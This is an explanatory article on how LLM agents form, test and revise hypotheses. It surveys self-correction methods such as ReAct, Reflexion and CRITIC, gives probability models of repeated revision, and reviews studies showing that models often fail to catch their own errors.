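# Hypothesis, verification and replanning loops in LLM agents

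## How a hypothesis, verification and replanning loop works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a repeated cycle. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a robot arm carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input before the next choice. In a hypothesis, verification and replanning loop, the agent starts from a guess, such as why a program crashes, which document answers a question, or where in a house the mug is. It gathers evidence with its tools, compares the evidence with the guess, and changes its plan when the two disagree. Coding assistants, research tools and household robots use such loops. They matter because an agent that builds on a wrong first guess can do a lot of useless work. Experiments are needed to find out whether the loop corrects wrong guesses and, when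 it doesn't, at which stage it fails. The results differ considerably between models.

*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and self-recovery in agents, gives a compact formal description. Write $g$ for the goal and $\tau_{\le t}$ for the trace, the time-ordered record of reasoning, actions and results up to step $t$. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on both:

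$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

$\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do next. In practice, the rule comes from the model and its scaffold, the surrounding program that formats prompts, runs tools and decides when to stop. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call the scaffold a harness in *Work Agents*. The formula has no separate term for a hypothesis. In a plain agent, the current guess is only text in the trace or an assumption implied by the actions, and no step requires the agent to check it. The loop has to come from the prompt, the scaffold or the model's training.

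### The four stages in one example

Suppose an online shop cuts the price of a kettle from £40 to £35 at nine o'clock. Half an hour later the website still shows £40, and the shop asks an agent to find out why. Staff enter prices in a main database, and the website reads from a copy that should update within seconds. To save work, the site also stores finished pages in a cache and serves them until they expire. The database copy has fallen behind, so even a newly built page shows the old price, but the agent guesses that the cache is serving a page from before nine.

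The agent first forms a hypothesis, which is the explanation or answer it currently treats as most likely. The hypothesis can be unstated, as when an agent clears a cache without saying that it suspects the cache. Next, the agent gathers tool feedback, which is information from outside the model, such as a search result, a measurement or the outcome of a test. It then compares the feedback with what the hypothesis predicts, and any mismatch is called a discrepancy. Finally, the agent keeps the hypothesis, revises it, or changes its plan.

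A lot depends on which test the agent picks.

| Test | Prediction if the cache is stale | Prediction if the database copy lags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload the product page | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Read the price in the main database | £35 | £35 | £35 |
| Request the page with the cache switched off | £35 | £40 | £40 |
| Read the price in the database copy | £35 | £40 | £40 |

The results of reloading the page and reading the main database fit the cache hypothesis and a lagging database copy equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two causes. Switching off the cache is a discriminating test because the competing hypotheses predict different results. The agent can run this test without having thought of the database copy, as long as it asks what result the cache hypothesis rules out.

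### When the plan changes and the belief does not

Suppose the agent clears the cache without running a discriminating test, and the page still shows £40 instead of the £35 expected under the cache hypothesis. The hypothesis may be wrong, or the step may have failed, perhaps because the command went to the wrong server and the old page is still in the cache. Xu and colleagues distinguish between an action the agent has attempted, a call the interface has accepted, an effect that has reached its target, and an effect the agent has also checked against the requirement. A reply of "request accepted" from the cache server shows only that the interface accepted the call, so the agent has to look inside the cache. If the old page is there, the step failed, and the agent should send the command to the right server. If the cache is empty and the rebuilt page still shows £40, the hypothesis is wrong.

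Replanning means changing the next actions, while belief revision means changing or dropping the hypothesis because of evidence. An agent can replan without revising any belief. For example, after finding the cache empty, it might restart the cache server, then delete the stored page by hand, then shorten how long the site stores pages. Each of these is a new plan and looks like a response to failure, but they all assume that the cache is at fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this pattern as typical of replans in the failed runs it examines.

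In a genuine belief revision, the agent drops the cache hypothesis, looks for another cause of the old price on a freshly built page, and proposes that the database copy lags. It checks when the copy last received a change and finds 8:52, which fits the new hypothesis. The agent changes its plan only after this check, and now plans to restart the copying process.

Some systems fix this order in their code. *Ego2World* (2026) turns videos of people cooking into simulated kitchens for testing planners. When an action fails there, or when the agent has not seen a needed object for too long, the baseline agent first updates its belief graph, which records where it believes things are, and then prompts the LLM for a new plan. The simulator checks success against the true state of the kitchen, so a plan that fits the belief graph can still fail.

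### Feedback from the model and feedback from tools

The loop took shape in four papers between October 2022 and May 2023. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had Google's PaLM-540B alternate written thoughts with actions and observations. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the input, so the model can state a plan, note that a search found nothing, and try other words. With a simple Wikipedia tool, ReAct was more accurate at checking factual claims than chain-of-thought prompting (step-by-step reasoning without tools), scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. It scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%, on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles. One frequent failure was that the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Researchers dispute why the method helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language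 Models* (2024) attributes its performance on household planning tasks to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, not to the interleaving of reasoning with action.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used no tools. One model wrote a draft, then criticised and rewrote it for up to four rounds. This is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its work from its own review, without new outside information. It worked well on tasks where a draft can be incomplete or clumsy. GPT-4's score for fitting a long list of required concepts into a sentence rose from 15% to 45%. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although it had got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so most of the wrong answers must have passed review. The gains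 exceeded five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the model was weaker at noticing errors than at repairing them.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to whole attempts. An actor tries the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next try. The evaluator, or verifier (whatever judges a result), varied by task, which affects how much can be concluded from the results. On HotpotQA, it compared the agent's answer with the known correct one, which an agent in real use would not have. In a simulated household, a hand-written rule caught repeated actions and overlong attempts. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and an interpreter ran them.

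Self-written tests fall between the two kinds of feedback. Running them gives the model external feedback, but the model chooses what to test and can overlook the same case in both the program and the tests. Among programs that passed all their self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on the HumanEval benchmark and 16.3% on MBPP, where GPT-4 did slightly worse with Reflexion than without it (77.1% against 80.1%). Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, because the model kept editing programs that were already correct. Tests without reflection left it at 60%, because the tests caught errors but the fixes did not address them. Using both raised it to 68%. On these problems, then, GPT-4 improved only when it had both tests to detect errors and reflection to help fix them.

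*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) provides a clear early comparison of tool feedback with self-review. In its method, a model answers a question, checks the answer with a search engine or a code interpreter, writes a critique based on the results, and corrects the answer, for up to three rounds on the question-answering tasks. The researchers also tested a version with the same prompts but no search engine, in which the model made up the evidence itself. On 500 questions from AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search and to 55.2% without it. The tool mattered less for arithmetic word problems, where the score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with an interpreter and to 77.0% without one. On one set of such problems, an older model, text-davinci-003, fell from 84.0% to 80.7% even with the interpreter. Much stronger models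 have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but comparing results with and without outside information is still the way to tell the two kinds of correction apart.

### Two systems that write the loop out

In those four methods the hypothesis stays inside the running text. Two systems from 2026 give it a place of its own.

Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that searches a collection of documents for findings that nobody has asked about. An explorer agent starts from a hypothesis, and at every turn it has to write down its current version, the evidence so far and a label for what it will do next:

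- *Keep*: there is no evidence yet in either direction.
- *Validate further*: the evidence leans towards the hypothesis but does not suffice.
- *Refine*: the evidence is tangential, and the agent makes small changes while keeping the core.
- *Revise*: there is direct counter-evidence, and the agent changes the hypothesis substantially.
- *Submit*: the evidence is enough, and the agent hands in a finding.

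The finding then goes to a separate verifier, without the explorer's reasoning or citations. The verifier splits the finding into small claims, searches for evidence on each, and marks each one as supported or not. If the average score is too low, the verifier sends its comments back to the explorer for another round.

Jia and colleagues summarize one run, which began with the hypothesis that public investment in health and care jobs may offset the fall in workers' share of national income that automation brings. The labels were, in order, *keep*, *refine*, *refine*, *refine* and *submit*. The searches found plenty of evidence on job numbers but none that measured the effect on workers' share of income, so the agent narrowed its claim, and the verifier gave the result 8 out of 10. *Refine* was a fair label each time because the agent lacked evidence for the effect but had not found evidence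 against it. Together, though, the refinements reduced an effect that had been central to the hypothesis to a caveat. The run never reached *revise*, so it does not show how the explorer handles evidence that flatly contradicts its hypothesis.

In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store a household robot's hypotheses as a list rather than as prose. Each entry is a guessed fact, for instance that there may be a plate in a certain fridge, with a value (true, false or unknown) and usually a condition for checking it, such as standing at the open fridge. GPT-4.1 proposes the entries, and in the main version a conventional planning program works out the actions. The planner's penalty for handling an object is ten times higher when the hypothesis about it is unknown than when it is confirmed, which moves the check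 to the front of the plan. When a check fails, the code marks the hypothesis false, logs it so that the model does not propose it again, and asks for alternatives before replanning.

When the robot was sent for a zero-sugar drink, it guessed that the drink was in the fridge, picked up a can there, rejected it after looking at the label, and found the right one on the kitchen island. At a microwave, it guessed that a button adds 10 seconds, saw the display rise by 5, and corrected the number before setting the timer to 40. Most of this version's failures came from the verification step. In one, the robot picked up a fish burger, classified it as chicken and carried on with the task. A strict rule for dropping refuted hypotheses doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the verifier reports a match. The robot's grip could also hide the identifying part of a package from its camera.

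### What a final-answer score leaves out

Most benchmarks in this field at first counted only correct final answers. That count can't show whether the loop corrected anything. The simplest reason is that the first guess may have been right. If the shop's cache had really been stale, an agent that couldn't revise its hypothesis would still have fixed the price on its first try.

A rise in the score between the first answer and the last is more informative, but it is a net figure. Gou and colleagues also ran a version of their method that attempts corrections only where the first answer was wrong, which allows a rough breakdown. On the 500 AmbigNQ questions, ChatGPT started with 259 correct answers and ended with 310, a gain of 51. When it tried to correct only wrong answers, it ended with 348. So the unrestricted loop corrected about 89 wrong answers and made about 38 right ones wrong.

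A wrong belief can also lead to a right answer. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct HotpotQA runs from each of two methods and found invented facts or reasoning in three of the ReAct runs (6%) and seven of the chain-of-thought runs (14%), though these are small samples. In the shop example, suppose the database copy catches up by itself a minute before the agent clears the cache for the third time. The page now shows £35, the agent reports a cache fault, and a test that checks only the price records a success. The same test would give zero to an agent that correctly traced the fault to the copy but had no permission to restart it.

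To establish that an agent corrected itself, a researcher has to know that its first hypothesis was wrong, that the agent received evidence against it, and that the agent changed the hypothesis because of that evidence. This requires the agent's trace, or an experiment in which the researcher controls the first hypothesis or the feedback.

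## What probability theory says about repeated checking and revision

On the AmbigNQ questions described above, ChatGPT with a search engine corrected about 37% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 15% of its right ones. These two rates and the starting accuracy $P_0$ fully determine the net change. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives the identity:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-P_0)\times\text{recovery rate} - P_0\times\text{harm rate}$$

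For ChatGPT, which started at 52%, this comes to 0.48 × 0.37 − 0.52 × 0.15, a gain of about 10 points.

A loop with the same two rates can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that accuracy improves only if the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by $P_0/(1-P_0)$. This multiplier is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one right answer in 19 ends up worse even if it corrects every mistake.

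Scores before and after revision aren't enough to work out how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich uses the example of a published result in which GPT-4 got 191 out of 200 answers right at first and 183 after reviewing its own work. The model may have spoiled 8 right answers and corrected none of its mistakes, or spoiled 17 and corrected all 9.

### Accuracy over many rounds

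Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend this accounting to repeated revision. Let $a$ be the chance that a right answer stays right in one round, $b$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and $P_t$ the accuracy after $t$ rounds. The right answers after a round are the ones that stayed right plus the ones the model has just corrected:

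$$P_t = aP_{t-1} + b(1-P_{t-1}) = (a-b)P_{t-1} + b$$

Accuracy settles when a round leaves it unchanged. Putting $P^*$ in place of both $P_t$ and $P_{t-1}$ and solving gives the limit:

$$P^* = \frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

Subtracting $P^*$ from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by $a-b$:

$$P_t = P^* + (a-b)^t(P_0-P^*)$$

Suppose that $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.20$. The limit is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the gap.

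| Rounds | Accuracy from a start of 0.60 | Accuracy from a start of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.716 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.789 | 0.806 |

At an accuracy of 0.80, corrections and new errors cancel out. The model corrects a fifth of the 20% of answers that are wrong and spoils a twentieth of the 80% that are right, and each change is worth 4 percentage points. This limit is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a model that starts below it.

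Accuracy in this model rises a lot when revision spoils fewer right answers. If right answers never become wrong ($a = 1$), accuracy approaches 1 for any $b$ above zero, and ten rounds at $b = 0.20$ raise it from 0.60 to 0.96. A perfect verifier would achieve $a = 1$ by stopping the loop at the first right answer.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, answer the same questions again for five rounds. They estimated $a$ and $b$ from a single round and used them to predict the rest. The predicted and measured curves are close in the paper's plots, but the paper gives no overall error. In a more demanding test, they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100% by supplying right or wrong first answers. Accuracy converged to the same value each time. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy on school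 mathematics problems fell towards a limit below its starting point.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the fit in *MarkovScale*. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on five mathematics benchmarks, the predicted limit differed from the accuracy reached by 2.88 points on average. The difference was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7 on the other two. Part of the agreement may be automatic, because once accuracy has settled, as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Rates counted over those late rounds will therefore reproduce the settled accuracy, whatever process led to it. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting five rounds from one.

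### What an average fix rate hides

The recurrence assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed. For a single question, this was reasonable in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, because the model received only the question and its latest answer, with nothing to indicate which round it was in. They also found that the averages of $a$ and $b$ over whole datasets stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B. In general, though, the average fix rate falls as the model corrects the easy mistakes and the harder ones remain.

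Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. In each round it has a 40% chance of correcting each of 50 of them and no chance of correcting the rest. Suppose also that it never changes a right answer to a wrong one. In the first round it corrects 20 answers, so the average fix rate is 0.20. At that rate, the recurrence gives 11 wrong answers after ten rounds and eventually none. But the model corrects only 12 of the remaining 80 in the second round, and about 7 of 68 in the third. After ten rounds just over 50 answers are still wrong, and nearly all of them will stay wrong however long the loop runs.

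Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give real cases in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, using the same two-state chain but for one problem at a time. Their model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, failed on 9 of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition even when they took the most common answer from 128 attempts. They then had the model check and rewrite its solution for up to 80 rounds, in 64 parallel runs per problem, and pooled the answers from each run's last ten rounds.

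| Problem | Right in single attempts | Right after the loop | Most common answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | Yes |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Yes |
| Lines across a disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | Yes |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0.0% | 25.2% | Yes |
| Function with two equal minima | 3.8% | 6.3% | No |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | No |
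| Sums of three cubes | 0.6% | 0.0% | No |
| Crossings of two graphs | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |

The loop solved five of the nine problems, including all four that had started above 5% accuracy. The fifth was the pentagon problem, which 128 separate attempts had missed. Starting accuracy was only a rough guide to which problems the loop could solve, since it solved the pentagon problem but not the other problem that had started at 0%. Three problems stayed at or near zero. Average accuracy over all the problems rose from 82.8% to 89.3% for the 2024 competition and from 74.4% to 83.4% for 2025, though some problems hardly improved. The method also used a lot of tokens, about 10 million for one of the hard problems.

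On three of the five solved problems, fewer than half of the loop's final answers were right, but the vote still succeeded because the wrong answers were scattered. The clearest case is the disk problem, where only 20% of the final answers were right but no single wrong answer was as common. If 20% is the long-run share, the model was four times as likely to spoil a right solution as to correct a wrong one. This kind of voting requires answers that can be compared exactly, which bug reports and research plans can't be.

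Liu and colleagues deliberately ignored the model's own verdict when deciding whether to continue. A version that accepted a solution after five passes in a row, and gave up after ten failures in a row, solved only two of the nine problems. Repeated passes are weak evidence when the verifier is overconfident. If it passes a wrong solution 90% of the time, and each verdict is independent, a wrong solution will pass five times in a row with probability 0.59. They prove that if five false passes in a row are at least as likely as a successful correction, a run that starts from a wrong solution and has no rule for giving up ends with a correct one at most half the time.

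Review may fix a smaller share of stronger models' mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round, to 68% and 61%. With a constant 20% chance of correction per round, DeepSeek would have reached about 49% by the third. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest included setting up the problem incorrectly, which recalculating doesn't fix. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three models can't establish it.

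Averages also transfer badly to questions with a different mix of complexity. Reitich gave Mistral worked solutions by Llama 3.2 to arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. Average rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a new sample with the same mix of levels to within 0.8 points. When the new sample contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, or 3.8 with separate rates for each level. The rates also depend on the whole procedure. Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%, while Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%.

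The recurrence describes tool-using agents even less well, because they usually keep their earlier attempts in the trace. A record of a failed attempt can stop an agent from trying it again, or it can lead the agent to repeat the same idea, as when ReAct repeated its earlier thoughts. In both cases, the probability that the next answer is right no longer depends only on whether the current one is right. Yang and colleagues tested only revision without tools and left outside feedback to future work.

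### Catching errors, fixing them and false alarms

A single fix rate combines noticing an error with repairing it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, separates the two for one step of a longer task. Let $p$ be the chance that the step is right before checking. The verifier flags a wrong step with probability $c$ (the catch rate), and the agent then repairs it with probability $r$ (the fix rate). The verifier also flags a right step with probability $f$ (the false-alarm rate), and the attempted repair damages it with probability $d$ (the breakage rate). After checking, the step is right with probability

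$$p' = p(1-fd) + (1-p)cr$$

In the notation of the recurrence, $a = 1-fd$ and $b = cr$. Subtracting $p$ from both sides shows that checking helps only when

$$(1-p)cr > pfd$$

Suppose a task has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. Without checking, the task succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Suppose a verifier then catches half of the errors, and 80% of the repairs work. It also raises false alarms on 2% of correct steps, and in half of those cases the agent breaks the step. Each step is then right 96.05% of the time, and the task succeeds 67% of the time. If the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, those figures drop to 92.25% and 45%, so the agent would do better without the verifier. The break-even false-alarm rate is about 4%. On a commercial system's spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar measured a catch rate of about 20% and a fix rate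 of about 75%. If those rates held for every step and there were no false alarms, the ten-step task would succeed 65% of the time.

Dastidar infers that checking matters more in longer tasks, which is true of the relative gain. With the better of the two verifiers, success on 50-step tasks rises from 7.7% to 13.3%, a relative gain of almost three quarters, compared with about one eighth on ten-step tasks. However, the absolute gain is slightly smaller on the 50-step tasks. Dastidar presents the prediction as a hypothesis that the system's data do not yet test.

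Raising $p$ to the tenth power assumes that steps fail independently. If errors cluster, the result can be far too pessimistic. Suppose 5% of tasks begin with a misread instruction that makes every step wrong, and all other tasks go perfectly. Each step is then right 95% of the time, and so is the whole task. Checking the ten steps separately would add little, because a single misreading causes all the errors in a failed task. A useful check would compare the agent's interpretation with the original instruction.

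The errors of a verifier and a generator can also be correlated. Two verifiers that each catch half of all errors catch 75% between them if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. A model that reviews its own work is probably closer to the second case, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also make it look correct. In a preliminary comparison, Dastidar replaced a small, specially trained verifier with the large model that had written the spreadsheets, and the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2 out of 400. This is only weak evidence of correlated errors, because the counts are very small and the trained verifier may have been better at the job.

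### How far one result should change a belief

These formulas treat each correction as a matter of chance. In an agent loop, a correction ought to happen because a result speaks against the hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a result warrants. For a hypothesis $H$ and a result $E$,

$$P(H\mid E) = \frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

where $P(H)$ is the prior, the belief before the result, and $P(E)$ is the probability of the result averaged over all the hypotheses under consideration. An agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic for a researcher to use it as a yardstick.

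In the example of the shop with the old price, suppose the agent gives the stale cache a probability of 0.8 and the lagging database copy 0.2. It requests the page with the cache switched off and gets £40. If the cache is at fault, this result has a probability of only 0.05, for instance because the switch failed. If the database copy lags, the probability is 0.95. The belief in the cache should fall to

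$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 0.17$$

An agent that still favours the cache after this result either trusts the test much less than these figures assume or has failed to revise its belief. Reloading the page normally, by contrast, leaves the belief at 0.8 even after a hundred reloads, because £40 is equally likely under both causes. Repeating the better test may also add little. Applying the rule a second time would lower the belief from 0.17 to 0.01, but if a broken switch produced the first £40, it would probably produce the second.

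Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the causes on the list. Suppose someone has typed £40 into the page's template, and the agent hasn't thought of this. With the cache off, the page shows £40, which favours the database copy by 19 to 1. The agent then reads the database copy and finds £35, which favours the cache by 19 to 1. The two results cancel out, so the agent's belief that the cache is at fault returns to 0.8, although the cache is working properly.

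Each listed cause gives this pair of results a probability of only 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95), so the results are unlikely whichever cause is true. That is a reason to look for another explanation, but an agent that compares only the two causes will miss it. The agent has to come up with the new explanation itself, though it can set aside some initial belief for causes it hasn't thought of. If it had set aside 0.05, and then worked out that a template error predicts each result with probability 0.95, its belief would now be 0.50 in the template, 0.40 in the cache and 0.10 in the database copy.

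### Which tests can refute a guess

An agent can easily choose a test that distinguishes two causes when both are on its list, but with only one guess it has to decide which cases to try. Psychologists have studied this choice with the 2-4-6 puzzle, which Wason (1960) introduced in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fitted, and announced the rule when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, and most of the others proposed a narrower rule, such as numbers increasing by two.

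The six successful students tried 8 sets on average before announcing a rule, and those whose first announcement was wrong tried fewer than 4. Telling students that their rule was wrong didn't always help. In more than half of these cases, the student's next set still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. This resembles an agent that replans without revising its belief.

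To test the guess "increasing by two", a person can try a set of numbers that fits it, such as 6, 8, 10 (a positive test), or one that does not, such as 2, 4, 7 (a negative test). For many years psychologists took a preference for positive tests as a sign of confirmation bias. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that the value of each kind of test depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

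| True rule, if the guess is "increasing by two" | Relation of the guess to the truth | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Narrower | None | 2, 4, 7 (fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Broader | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | None |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits) |
| Increasing by two | Equal | None | None |

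Wason's puzzle belongs in the first row, where a student who tries only positive tests will always hear "yes" and never learn of the mistake. In the second row, a student who tries only negative tests will never learn of it. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses the same classification to judge the tests that LLMs choose, in games built mostly around guesses that are too narrow.

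Outside the puzzle, an investigator doesn't know which row applies, but Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often more likely than negative ones to refute a wrong guess. Suppose that 1% of requests to a website fail, and an agent guesses that the failures come from one browser version, which also accounts for 1% of requests. In fact, only half of that browser's requests fail, and half of all failures come from other browsers. A positive test, a request from that browser, refutes the guess if it succeeds, which happens half the time. A negative test, a request from any other browser, refutes the guess if it fails, which happens only about once in 200 tries because the remaining failures are spread over 99% of the traffic. When the guess and the truth each cover the same share $q$ of all cases, a positive test is $(1-q)/q$ times as likely as a negative test to refute a wrong guess,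 or 99 times as likely here. The shares are not equal in Wason's puzzle, since far more sets of numbers increase than increase by exactly two.

Feedback from real tools contains errors, so a single surprising result doesn't prove a guess wrong. When feedback is unreliable in this way, Klayman and Ha recommend the kind of test whose chance of contradicting the guess most exceeds the error rate that even the best possible rule would have. If one request in 50 fails at random, a single failure from another browser gives little evidence about the agent's guess.

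A positive test can also fail to distinguish between hypotheses at all. In experiments that Klayman and Ha discuss, people who wanted to find out whether someone was an extrovert often asked how that person would liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts gave similar answers because the question assumed the person would want to liven one up, so the answers didn't help to tell them apart.

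## Experiments in which models check their own answers without tools

Some early successes of self-review came from loops that used the correct answer to decide when to stop. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran self-review loops with and without an answer key. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed its answer in writing and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop at the first match. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA, this time without a search tool.

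| Model and dataset | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The answer key acted as a perfect verifier, so accuracy could not fall. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. Such guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its work.

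Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it did change an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Llama-2's accuracy fell much further, from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy.

Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to earlier results. The first is that a fair comparison gives every method the same number of model responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The second is that some first prompts were weak. In the sentence-writing task on which Madaan and colleagues had reported large gains, the review prompt described the task more fully than the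 first prompt did. With those prompts, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after it.

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier study in which models successfully corrected their work on general tasks using their own prompted feedback.

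### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find an error and whether they could repair it, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four kinds of puzzle, and a program did so for the fifth. Five models then had to name that step or state that there was no mistake.

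GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% overall, and GPT-3.5 reached at most 14.8%. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were, which suggests that the mistakes were not obscure. When the models judged every step separately and reasoned about each one, they more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

Models were better at repairing mistakes than at finding them. When Tyen and colleagues gave a model the true location of a mistake and had it go back to that step, accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong. The locations came from the annotations, so this result shows what repair could achieve with a perfect detector. A small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model, so detection could be improved without an answer key.

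*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026) complicates this division. It found that hints about an error's location made correction worse in all the models tested. This may be because a hint leaves the faulty reasoning in the model's context, whereas returning to the step that contains the error lets the model rewrite it from scratch.

### The same error in the model's own reply

A model that misses its own mistake may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these cases by changing only where the error appears. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. In one condition, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the other, it stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently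 knows the right answer. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained in long reasoning. The table gives the results on the 448 harder problems, with the blind spots calculated from Tsui's accuracy figures.

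| Model | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Blind spot | Own reply, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% | 46.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.0% | 26.3% | 55% | 54.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0% | 45.5% | 36% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65.8% | 5.8% | 91% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% | 44.2% |
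| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.9% | 19.4% | 75% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% | 77.2% |
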